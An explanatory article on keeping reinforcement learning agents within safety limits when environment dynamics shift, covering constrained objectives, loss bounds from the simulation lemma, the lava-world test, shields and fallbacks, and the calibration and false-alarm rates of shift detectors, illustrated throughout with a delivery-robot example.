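# Keeping reinforcement learning agents safe when the environment's dynamics change

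## What does it mean for an agent to stay safe when its environment's dynamics change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used it to control robots, cars and drones, often after training the agent in a simulator. The agent trains under one set of physical rules, but those rules may change once it is at work, for example when a floor ices over, a limb breaks or a load shifts. An action that was harmless in training can then cause damage, and the agent may have no experience of the new conditions. The problem is how to keep the agent within its safety limits after the change, and how useful it can remain.

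Reinforcement learning problems are usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′. The transition model, or dynamics, consists of the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of each next state, given the current state and action. The policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest value, which is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ below 1. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that control engineers work on the same problem in different notation, writing the next state as a function of state and action plus a disturbance, and minimising costs instead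 of maximising rewards.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can use a short path, use a long path or wait on every trip. The short path gives a reward of 10 if the robot arrives and −100 if it falls. The chance of a fall there is 0.01 in training and 0.10 after a frost.

| Choice | Reward | Expected reward in training | Expected reward after frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 10, or −100 for a fall | 8.9 | −1 |
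| Long path | 6, no falls | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short path is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 before the frost and 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1 after it, so the best choice has become the worst even though the policy hasn't changed. A much milder frost would also make it the wrong choice. With a fall probability of p, the short path is worth 10 − 110p, which makes it worse than the long path once p exceeds about 0.036 and worse than waiting once p exceeds about 0.091. In tasks with many steps, the loss from an unchanged policy can also accumulate over the steps.

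Putting a price of 100 on a fall has a weakness, which is that a large enough reward can outbid it. If a quick delivery earned 18 instead of 10, the short path would be worth 6.2 in the frost and would again beat the long one, with the robot falling on every tenth trip. The constrained Markov decision process keeps danger in a separate account. It adds a safety cost c(s, a), for instance 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the following version among the most popular:

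maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The discount factor for costs may differ from the one for rewards. A violation is an event or total cost that breaks the stated safety limit. Both expectations depend on the transition model, so a permitted policy can become forbidden when the dynamics change. With a limit of 0.02 falls per trip, the robot may take the short path in training. After the frost, the expected number of falls on the same path is five times the limit.

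### Kinds of change

The nominal dynamics are the transition model under which the policy was trained. A dynamics shift is a difference between that model and the transition model at deployment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts this and other disturbances by where they enter. Noise can corrupt the state or reward that the agent observes. A malfunction can alter an action after the agent chooses it but before it is executed. The environment can also differ from the nominal one in its transition model or its reward.

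An altered action counts here as a change in dynamics, since a motor that delivers half the commanded torque changes which state comes next. A dirty camera does not change the dynamics. The ground is as slippery as before, but the robot errs because it misjudges where it is. A change in reward, such as a customer no longer caring about speed, leaves everything the robot has learned about falling true, whereas a dynamics shift makes that knowledge out of date. Run and Ding (2026) write in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old evidence about actions and outcomes then "misleads planning, credit assignment, or value estimation".

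Shifts also differ in their timing, and Run and Ding connect each pattern to a different demand on the agent. After an abrupt shift, such as an overnight frost, the agent needs to detect the change quickly and drop old evidence. During gradual drift, such as a tyre wearing down over months, it needs to track a moving target steadily. If conditions recur, as frost does every winter, old evidence becomes useful again, and an agent that has discarded it must start over.

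Experiments on "changing dynamics" can therefore test quite different abilities. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) removed a leg from a simulated running robot and later restored it. A change came every million time steps, and they assumed that the agent knows when each one happens. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies a hidden quantity that drifts, for example along a noisy sine wave, and may return to earlier values without the agent being told, so success in the first setting is weak evidence of success in the second.

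When conditions recur, catastrophic forgetting also becomes a problem, because a network trained on new conditions can lose what it learned earlier, including safe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that returns to terrain it has already crossed and should not have to relearn it. Under their formal definition of the problem, the policy must respect the cost limits of the current condition and every earlier one, while losing no more than a set amount of reward on the earlier ones.

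Some shifts are parametric, meaning that the equations keep the same form but a number in them changes, such as friction, mass, wind, or the torso length of a simulated robot, which Gu and colleagues change from 0.3 to 0.5 in one example. The standard model for such shifts is the hidden-parameter Markov decision process (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013). Its transition model is p(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ is a short list of numbers that the agent cannot observe. In their example, an agent that has swung several bats of different weights and lengths should need only a few observations of a new bat to estimate θ, which determines the rest of the dynamics.

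The original model assumes that the hidden numbers stay constant during a task and that the agent knows when they have changed, because it has picked up a new bat. The delivery robot has no such cue on the first icy morning. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety cost to the model and has the agent infer the hidden numbers, such as friction or gravity, from the transitions it observes.

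A structural shift changes which equations apply. When Coursey and colleagues removed a limb, its sensor readings disappeared and commands to its joints had no effect, which changing the friction coefficient cannot reproduce. The border between parametric and structural shifts depends partly on the modeller's choices, though. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) describe each actuator by an effectiveness between a known minimum above zero and 1, so a weakened joint is a parametric shift in their model, which doesn't cover joints that have failed completely.

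Nguyen and Huynh also point out that some shifts can go unnoticed. If a robot's current task hardly uses a joint, damage to that joint may not change the robot's observed behaviour. The fault then matters only when a later task needs the joint, and passive observation would not have revealed it beforehand.

### What "safe" can mean

Researchers define safety differently, and the same agent can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. The constraint in the formula above applies only on average, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the damage. If total damage may never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay at or below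 five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average five units of damage, but under the second, about a third of episodes exceed five and roughly one in eight exceeds ten.

One alternative, called a chance constraint, is to limit the probability that anything bad happens over a whole period. This is harder to meet than the per-trip figures suggest. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each trip has a 63% chance of falling at least once in a hundred trips.

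An even stricter requirement is that the agent never violate the limit, or mathematically, that it satisfy the limit almost surely (with probability 1). *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with constraints that must hold in this sense even during training, a requirement that arises in planetary exploration and healthcare. For the delivery robot, it rules out the short path from the start, with or without frost. This requirement is hard to meet when the dynamics change, because someone must show that no violation will occur under dynamics the agent has not yet learned, and a proof that relies on the nominal transition model does not show this.

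An intermediate requirement, specific to changing environments, is that the agent commits no violations during the transition, while it is still finding out what has happened. Coursey and colleagues call such passing violations unacceptable in physical systems, yet their experiments use what they call soft constraints, which need to hold only on average. Kwon and colleagues limit the average cost per step over an unlimited horizon, so a finite burst of violations just after a shift adds nothing to that average, however severe.

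If the robot makes 20 trips on the icy short path before switching to the long one for the next 480, it can expect two falls. That is 0.004 per trip over the season, a fifth of the permitted 0.02. But on the first 20 trips the expected rate was 0.1, five times the limit. A method's safety therefore has to be judged on the first steps after the shift as well as over the long run.

Engineers want a system to degrade gracefully, which means that it loses performance gradually, or retreats to a planned reduced service, while staying within its safety limits. A robot degrades gracefully if it switches to the long path when the frost arrives, or stays at home until it can tell which path is passable. It earns less than 8.9 per trip but does not fall.

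### Three ways to respond

In AI safety, the problem first appeared under the broader name of robustness to distributional change, where a system learns from one distribution of data and then has to work on another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of the paper's examples was a cleaning robot that had found harsh materials useful on factory floors and then used them in an office. The paper's goals were for such systems to often perform well on the new distribution and to recognise when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or ask a human.

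A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small test for reinforcement learning agents. An agent learns to reach a goal past a lake of lava, and at test time the bridge over the lake has moved by one cell. Leike and colleagues named two possible remedies. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can choose in advance the route that stays farthest from the lava. They wanted both, because reacting does not help against a change that happens between two sensor readings. These two remedies and the conservative action of the 2016 paper correspond closely to the three families of methods in use today.

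A fallback is a simple behaviour, such as stopping or using a conservative controller, that takes over when the learned policy is no longer trustworthy. The monitor decides when the fallback takes over and when the learned policy regains control. For the delivery robot, the natural fallback is to wait. Waiting earns no reward, but it requires only a sign that something is wrong, not knowledge of how slippery the path has become.

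Robust policy optimisation takes place before deployment. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, a collection of transition models that might turn out to be true, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across the set. *ADARL* (2025) gives this as the standard formulation. If the designer includes both the dry and the icy path, the robot takes the long path all year. Domain randomisation is a looser version of this approach that trains one policy across many randomly drawn simulated dynamics, usually aiming for good average performance instead of the best worst case. In both methods the controller stays fixed after the shift, as *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) notes of domain randomisation and adversarial training.

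Online adaptation covers any adjustment to new dynamics during deployment, with or without changing the policy's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. Control engineers have pursued the idea since the 1960s; Vernade and colleagues mention early controllers for high-performance aircraft and industrial plants that adjusted themselves in real time. Kwon and colleagues adapt without retraining. They estimate the hidden dynamics from recent observations and give the policy that estimate as an extra input. Re-optimisation, or relearning, is online adaptation that replaces the policy, by further training or planning for the changed dynamics. For the delivery robot, this means estimating the new chance of a fall and choosing a path again. If it can estimate that chance only by walking the short path, every trial carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall. Whether the estimate is worth the falls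 depends on how many trips remain before the thaw.

Designers can combine these methods. Many add a shield, a filter that checks each proposed action and replaces those predicted to be unsafe. A shield can protect either a fixed policy or one that is still learning. Nguyen and Huynh combine adaptation with a fallback. Their agent first probes its own actuators, then prepares a corrected policy for each task it might face and computes a cautious lower estimate of that policy's return. If the estimate reaches a preset minimum, the agent uses the corrected policy. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

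## How much can an unchanged policy lose?

The simplest response to a dynamics shift is to keep the policy unchanged, and this is the baseline for all other responses. For the delivery robot, the frost cut the unchanged policy's value from 8.9 to −1 in a single decision. Most tasks involve hundreds of decisions, and one wrong turn can change where the agent is for the rest of the task, so a small change in the transition model can cause a disproportionately large loss. The simulation lemma limits how large that loss can be. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration, but it applies whenever the same policy runs under two different transition models.

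### The simulation lemma

In the lemma, the L1 error measures how much the dynamics have changed. For a given state, it is the sum of the absolute differences between each possible next state's probability under the old model and under the new one. The largest L1 error over all states is ε. If a step that always succeeded now fails one time in a hundred, the probability of success has dropped by 0.01 and that of failure has risen by 0.01, so ε is 0.02. The share of probability that has moved is half of ε.

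Suppose that every step pays a reward between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, no policy can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If only the transitions change, the lemma gives this limit for any fixed policy and any starting state:

|V_old − V_new| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

On the first step, a share ε/2 of the probability moves to different next states, at worst from a state worth 100 to one worth nothing. With ε = 0.02, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, or 0.99 after discounting. The same loss can occur on every later step, discounted once more each time, so the total is 0.99 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 99. By this argument, an agent could lose 99 of a possible 100 because one transition in a hundred goes differently.

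That figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to how the calculation adds up errors. At every step, it counts another 0.01 of the probability as moved, as if none had moved before. The total reaches 1 after 100 steps and then keeps growing, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that the old and new processes have not yet diverged. At each step, at least a share 1 − ε/2 of the remaining overlap survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With ε = 0.02, this lower limit falls to a half after 69 steps and to 0.37 after 100. As long as the two processes coincide, they earn the same reward. Once they have diverged, the loss is at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

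|V_old − V_new| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which is about 100 − 50.3 = 49.7, half the classic figure.

This is the lowest possible general bound that uses only ε and γ, because a simple environment reaches it exactly. Before the shift, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. After the shift, it has a 0.01 chance at each step of moving to a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The value of the first state falls from 100 to 50.3. The shift has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.

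| L1 error ε | Transitions that go differently | Classic bound on the loss | Tight bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two bounds are nearly equal for very small shifts, but for large shifts the classic bound exceeds 100, the most the agent could lose.

The length of the task affects the worst possible loss as much as the size of the shift does. Lobel and Parr also give a version of their bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With ε = 0.02, the worst possible loss is about 4% of the maximum reward in a task of 10 steps, 37% in a task of 100 steps and 90% in a task of 1,000.

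All these figures compare one policy's performance under two sets of dynamics. An engineer may also want to know how far the old policy falls short of the best policy for the new dynamics. That shortfall can be up to twice the bound, because the training model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and also underestimate the value of the best one. In the running example, twice the bound is more than 99 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

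### The same bound for safety costs

The bounds also hold for safety cost, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the quantity being summed is good or bad. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, a policy that incurred no cost in training can have an expected discounted cost of 49.7 after a shift of ε = 0.02.

One precaution would be to train the policy to a limit stricter than the real one by the size of the bound. This is practical only for tiny shifts. To guarantee that the cost rises by no more than 1 on the scale of 100, ε must stay below about 0.0002, which means at most about one altered transition in ten thousand. By the same overlap argument, the probability that a rare accident has happened by step t can rise by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, which is 63 percentage points after 100 steps when ε = 0.02.

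These are worst cases. They depend on how large the shift is but not on where it occurs, even though frost on a path the robot never uses causes no loss.

### Why the best policy can be fragile

Optimising a policy can lead it to the states where a change in dynamics does the most damage. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, show this with two nearly identical environments. The agent chooses once between going right and going left. Going right gives a reward of 1 immediately. Going left leads through a long chain of states to a single reward at the end, worth 1.01 after discounting. In the first environment, every step along the chain succeeds, so always going left is the best policy, by one per cent.

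In the second environment, each step along the chain succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to a dead end with no reward. The L1 error is again 0.02. Going left is now worth 1.01 × 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of risky steps. That is 0.91 for ten steps, 0.37 for a hundred and less than 0.01 for five hundred, while going right is still worth 1. The policy that is optimal in the first environment goes left, so on a long chain it loses nearly all its value in the second. Choosing a direction at random would do better. Robust policy optimisation over both environments would select going right, which is worth only 0.01 less than going left in the first.

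Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to sparse reward. The only reward comes at the end, so a slip at any point loses all of it. If the same total were spread equally over a chain of a hundred steps, going left would still be worth 0.63 in the second environment, compared with 0.37 when it all comes at the end.

The example is artificial, but there is reason to expect something similar whenever an agent trains in a learned simulator. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that a powerful optimiser will find and exploit small simulator errors that can offer high returns unavailable in reality. They point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the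 policy will lose little. The simulation lemma instead requires the error to be small in every state.

### Slopes and cliffs

Losses can grow gradually with the size of the shift or occur suddenly. For the delivery robot, the loss is gradual, since each extra percentage point of fall risk lowers the value of the short path by 1.1. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate losses for a simulated running robot from published results of the Robust Gymnasium benchmark. The robot's policy, trained without noise, earned a return of 5,751 under nominal dynamics. Random noise in its actions reduced this to 3,790 (a 34% loss) at a standard deviation of 0.10 and to 3,072 (a 47% loss) at 0.15. When losses grow gradually like this, falling performance can give some warning before they become severe.

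Near a cliff, an agent may not detect the change until it falls. Moving a bridge by just one cell raises ε to 2, its largest possible value, because in the affected cells a step that always led to safe ground now always leads off the bridge. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tight bound then allows a loss of 99 out of 100, which is all the reward after the first step.

### The lava world test

Leike and colleagues' lava world is a cliff of this kind. Reaching the goal past the lava lake earns 50 points, each step loses the agent 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test, the bridge is shifted either up or down, chosen at random. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on the original layout. They deliberately used only that layout, because an agent trained on many lava worlds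 would not have needed to generalise very far.

Both algorithms failed the test, with Rainbow averaging −72.5 points per episode and A2C averaging −78.5. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall for an entire episode.

These averages combine a dangerous failure with a harmless one, and the harmless one lowers them more. An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps scores −100, while one that runs into the lava within a few steps loses little more than 50 because the episode ends there. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) avoids this problem in a similar set of lava grids by separately measuring the percentage of environments in which the agent reaches the goal and the percentage in which it enters the lava. An agent that runs out of time counts towards neither percentage.

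Later work used the test to compare remedies. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a variant of these grids and then placed new obstacles across its learned path. When the agent followed its unchanged policy, it hit them. With a shield that replaced each unsafe move with a stop, the agent stayed safe but never got past the obstacles. With a shield that also simulated a short way ahead to choose among the safe moves, it reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route. Both shields used a safety model that already included the new obstacles, so the experiment doesn't test how an agent would detect them.

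Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the lava world to text and gave it to four language models released in 2025. The models received the grid and the available moves but no description of the task. Their average scores ranged from −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, against a maximum of about 40. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column, concluded that it was below the gap, and moved up into the lava.

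None of the four models had first mastered the original layout, so these scores probably measure weak spatial reasoning more than the effect of a shift. Çağatan and Zhao also successfully trained smaller models on the task by reinforcement learning. These models' validation scores closely followed their training scores, but there is no separate result for a layout withheld from training, which is what the 2017 test measured.

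The lava world also may not involve a dynamics shift, depending on how the state is defined. If the state is just the agent's position, moving the bridge changes the transition model. But Leike and colleagues' agents could see the whole grid. If the state includes the map, the rules are the same as before and the agent has started from an unfamiliar state, which is how Wibowo and colleagues classify changes to a fixed layout. Seeing the map makes this test easier than the frost case in one respect. An agent that had learned to avoid lava wherever it appears could pass, whereas a robot may be unable to see that a path has become slippery.

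### What a fair test must measure

A single average return can hide most of the important effects of a shift. Wibowo and colleagues propose several measurements around the change, with performance scaled from 0 to 1. They record the immediate change in performance, before the agent has learned from the new conditions, and then the lowest point. They also record how long performance takes to return to a preset target and its level at the end of a fixed period.

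In their own experiment, three algorithms kept learning in a 30 × 30 grid where the obstacles began to move after 250 episodes. PPO recovered only a little. DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, but over the 150 episodes after the shift, its success rate averaged roughly 19 percentage points lower than without a shift.

Their framework does not count violations separately, and the number can't be inferred from a success rate because an agent in their grid can hit several obstacles and still reach the goal. A fair test therefore needs to measure at least the size of the performance drop, the violations during it, the recovery time and the final performance.

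The delivery robot shows how these can conflict. Over the same 500 trips in the frost, we can compare the robot that switches to the long path after 20 trips with one that never changes its policy and one that waits at home for 100 trips before taking the long path.

| Robot | Lowest expected reward per trip | Expected falls | Trips before recovery | Final expected reward per trip | Total expected reward |
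|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | −1 | 50 | No recovery | −1 | −500 |
| Switches after 20 trips | −1 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 2,860 |
| Waits for 100 trips | 0 | 0 | 100 | 6 | 2,400 |

The robot that falls twice earns more total reward than the one that never falls, and both reach the same final level. The cautious robot does better only on its lowest point and number of falls.

A fair test of recovery compares the robot's final performance with the best that a safe policy could achieve under the new dynamics. If the target were the robot's earlier 8.9 per trip, even a robot that had found the best policy for the frost would count as never having recovered.

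## Can an agent tell that the dynamics have changed?

In the last example, one delivery robot switched to the long path after 20 icy trips and another waited at home, so both had somehow noticed the frost. Usually nobody tells an agent that its dynamics have changed, so it needs a detector, which is a program that checks its stream of states and actions and raises an alarm when they no longer fit the nominal dynamics.

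### Familiar states, new effects

Researchers often use "out of distribution" for anything unlike the training data. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of case. In state-based cases, the agent reaches a state that it rarely met in training, as when a delivery robot strays into a car park. In environment-based cases, which include dynamics shifts, the state is familiar but the agent's actions have new effects.

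A detector that compares individual states with the training states can miss a change in dynamics. Suppose a robot brakes on ice for the first time and slides half a metre further than usual. Its position and speed before and after braking may both be familiar from training, and only the combination of state, action and next state is unusual. The detector will not flag the change until the robot slides into an unfamiliar state, which may be too late.

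Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this blind spot on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Partway through each episode, they began multiplying every change of state by a constant factor. They graded detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random score from the changed condition is higher than a random score from the normal condition, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three detectors that use single states scored 0.54 to 0.55, while two that predict the next state from the current state and action scored 0.87 and 0.95.

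The gap depends on the task. In a small version of the video game Breakout with the same kind of change, the single-state detectors scored 0.78 to 0.84, and the two predictors scored 0.73 and 0.83. The altered dynamics probably soon produced screens that were unfamiliar even when viewed individually.

### Scoring prediction errors

An engineer can build a detector from transition predictions by running the policy under the nominal dynamics, recording the transitions, and training a model on them to predict each next state. During deployment, the detector compares each prediction with the actual next state and uses the size of the error as its score. If the model predicts that a robot will stop in 1.0 metre and it takes 1.5 metres, the error is 0.5 metres.

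Random environments make changes in dynamics harder to detect, because even a perfect model cannot predict a random outcome exactly. PEDM, a detector that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several networks that each predict a range of possible next states. It draws samples from all of them and scores the real outcome by its distance to the nearest sample, so the score is high only when no sample is close.

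Prashant and colleagues instead train five networks to compress and rebuild the next state, given the previous one. The networks rebuild common transitions well and rare ones badly. This detector scored between 0.70 and 0.86 in four simulated environments with altered gravity, mass and similar parameters, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for PEDM.

A large prediction error shows that something is surprising, but it may not be dangerous. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares predictions several steps ahead with later measurements and applies a fixed threshold to the error. It explicitly assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the model's error is high, because both learned from the same data. But a heavier parcel might change how the delivery robot bounces without making any path unsafe. Conversely, a rise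 in fall risk from 1% to 4% is enough to make the short path the wrong choice, but may barely change the average error.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The detector still needs a threshold. Suppose the engineer has set aside 99 prediction errors from normal transitions that were not used to train the model. If a new error also comes from a normal transition, and the 100 errors are interchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. If the alarm sounds only when the new error exceeds all 99 others, a normal transition therefore has a 1% chance of triggering it, even if the model is poor.

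Conformal prediction is the general method of ranking a new score against such a calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use it to give each new point a p-value. With n calibration errors, and larger errors counting as stranger, the formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

For a new normal point, the probability that p is at or below any chosen level t is at most t. The same ranking also bounds prediction errors. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 0.3 metres, the next normal outcome has at least a 90% probability of being within 0.3 metres of its prediction. Some shields rely on such bounds.

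The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. If a set has 99 errors and the alarm sounds for any new error above the largest, about 37% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 14% give one above 2%. With a larger set of 999 errors and an alarm for the top ten ranks out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of sets give a rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though a detector that uses them can miss more outliers.

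The guarantee also assumes that data points are independent, which successive steps of an episode are not. Even if they were, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would produce at least one alarm in 99% of normal 500-step episodes. It is sounder to calibrate on whole episodes, for example by recording the largest error in each one.

Most importantly, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed shifts. Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ, but they calibrate only on data from the training environment. Their algorithm sorts the normal errors and puts the threshold a fraction δ of the way up, so with δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors lie above it. A single network would then catch 95% of shifted transitions, provided that shifts don't tend to make errors smaller, but it would also flag about 95% of normal ones. They acknowledge the high false-alarm rate and reduce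 it by requiring all five networks to agree, which also makes missed shifts more likely.

No detector calibrated on normal data alone can guarantee both few false alarms and few misses for every shift. The hidden joint damage that Nguyen and Huynh describe is a counterexample to any such guarantee. If a damaged robot and a healthy one produce identically distributed observations under the current policy, any passive detector raises alarms equally often for both, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 1% of such faults.

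### Two statistics instead of a model

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, dispense with the transition model. For each sensor reading, their detector takes the ten latest values and computes two numbers. One is the mean. The other is the similarity of the latest value to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the other nine, and s and σ are constants that set the scale. Suppose s = 1.5 and σ² = 9. If nine readings of 1.0 precede a jump to 2.0, k falls from 1.5 to 0.55, while the mean rises only from 1.0 to 1.1. If all ten readings settle at 1.5 instead, k stays at its normal value, but the mean rises to 1.5. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then scores each pair of k and mean by how easily random cuts separate it from the training data.

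DEEDEE's reported accuracy gain of about 5 points is its average lead in AUROC, on a scale of 100, over DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794 features per window. That gain comes from tests that add noise to the sensors and leave the dynamics unchanged. When the noise altered the transitions, DEEDEE averaged 79 and DEXTER 70, with most of the gain on Reacher, a simulated arm. On a third set of tests, which included heavier bodies and constant outside forces, DEEDEE did about 3 points worse than DEXTER. Under a severe outside force on Reacher, DEEDEE scored 65, while PEDM scored 98. A few simple statistics can therefore catch many disturbances but miss some that a transition model detects easily.

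DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train and DEXTER about 20 minutes, which is the roughly 600-fold saving in compute. PEDM took 4 minutes.

### Benchmarks and a misleading trend

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of one trained policy and tested each fault on 20 more, introducing it at step 166 of 500. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.87. Noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings were almost perfectly detectable, with scores of at least 0.998 for the best detector. Changes in dynamics were harder. PEDM ranked first on all three, with these results:

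| Change in dynamics | AUROC | False alarms per normal step when catching 95% of changed steps | Average steps until alarm, out of 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden scaling of every movement | 0.93 | 17% | 297 |
| Scaling that builds up over 200 steps | 0.87 | 49% | 326 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | 0.64 | 88% | No alarm |

Larger changes were also easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 1.15 times their normal size and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times.

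A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM's delays were long because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Many scores after the change were higher than normal for that moment but still below this threshold. A detector using simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.90 on the sudden change, but raised its alarm after an average of 27 steps.

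The way researchers calculate AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. If they compare scores after the fault with scores before it in the same episode, they may mistake ordinary changes for the effect of the fault, because prediction errors often rise late in an episode anyway, for instance when a craft touches the ground. In their November 2026 study of 15 detectors, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of completely normal episodes as changed, and eight of the detectors appeared to detect a change even though none had occurred.

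To correct for this, they compare scores at matching times, such as step 300 of a faulty episode and step 300 of a normal episode with the same random seed. In OOD-RL-Bench, this correction reduced PEDM's average from 0.94 to 0.87. The average for a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance.

A deployed detector can make a similar correction by subtracting the normal score for each time step. In the November study, this shortened the average delay by 16 steps compared with a single correction for the whole episode. The method requires episodes that follow a similar course, which a robot that works continuously does not have. It also needs many normal episodes. With only 20, a conformal p-value calibrated separately for each time step cannot fall below 1/21, or about 5%.

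The study's best detector, which compares forward and backward predictions, averaged 0.96 against PEDM's 0.92. A version using only forward predictions performed about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner. This ranking comes from tests on three sensor faults and a stuck actuator, so it is limited evidence about changes such as ice or extra weight.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when shifts are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has a shift. The detector catches 95% of shifts and raises an alarm in 1% of normal episodes. In 100,000 episodes, it catches 95 of the 100 shifts and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 episodes. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

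| Episodes with a shift | Real alarms if 1% of normal episodes raise one | Real alarms if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Published detectors are often far from these rates. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that about 5% of normal time steps would raise an alarm, or about 25 steps in a 500-step episode.

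Whether a low share of real alarms is acceptable depends on how much the agent loses by responding to each alarm and how much harm a real alarm prevents. If the delivery robot waits out one trip per alarm, it loses 89 points to ten false alarms in a thousand trips. That loss is worth accepting if a real alarm prevents 500 trips on ice, with their 50 expected falls, but not if the ice would have melted after one trip. People may also start ignoring a detector that is usually wrong.

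Waiting for confirmation helps when a shift lasts. If the robot reacts only after alarms in two consecutive episodes, and false alarms occur independently, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The detector still catches 90% of shifts, and about 90% of confirmed alarms are real. However, the robot has to run a second episode under the changed dynamics before it reacts.

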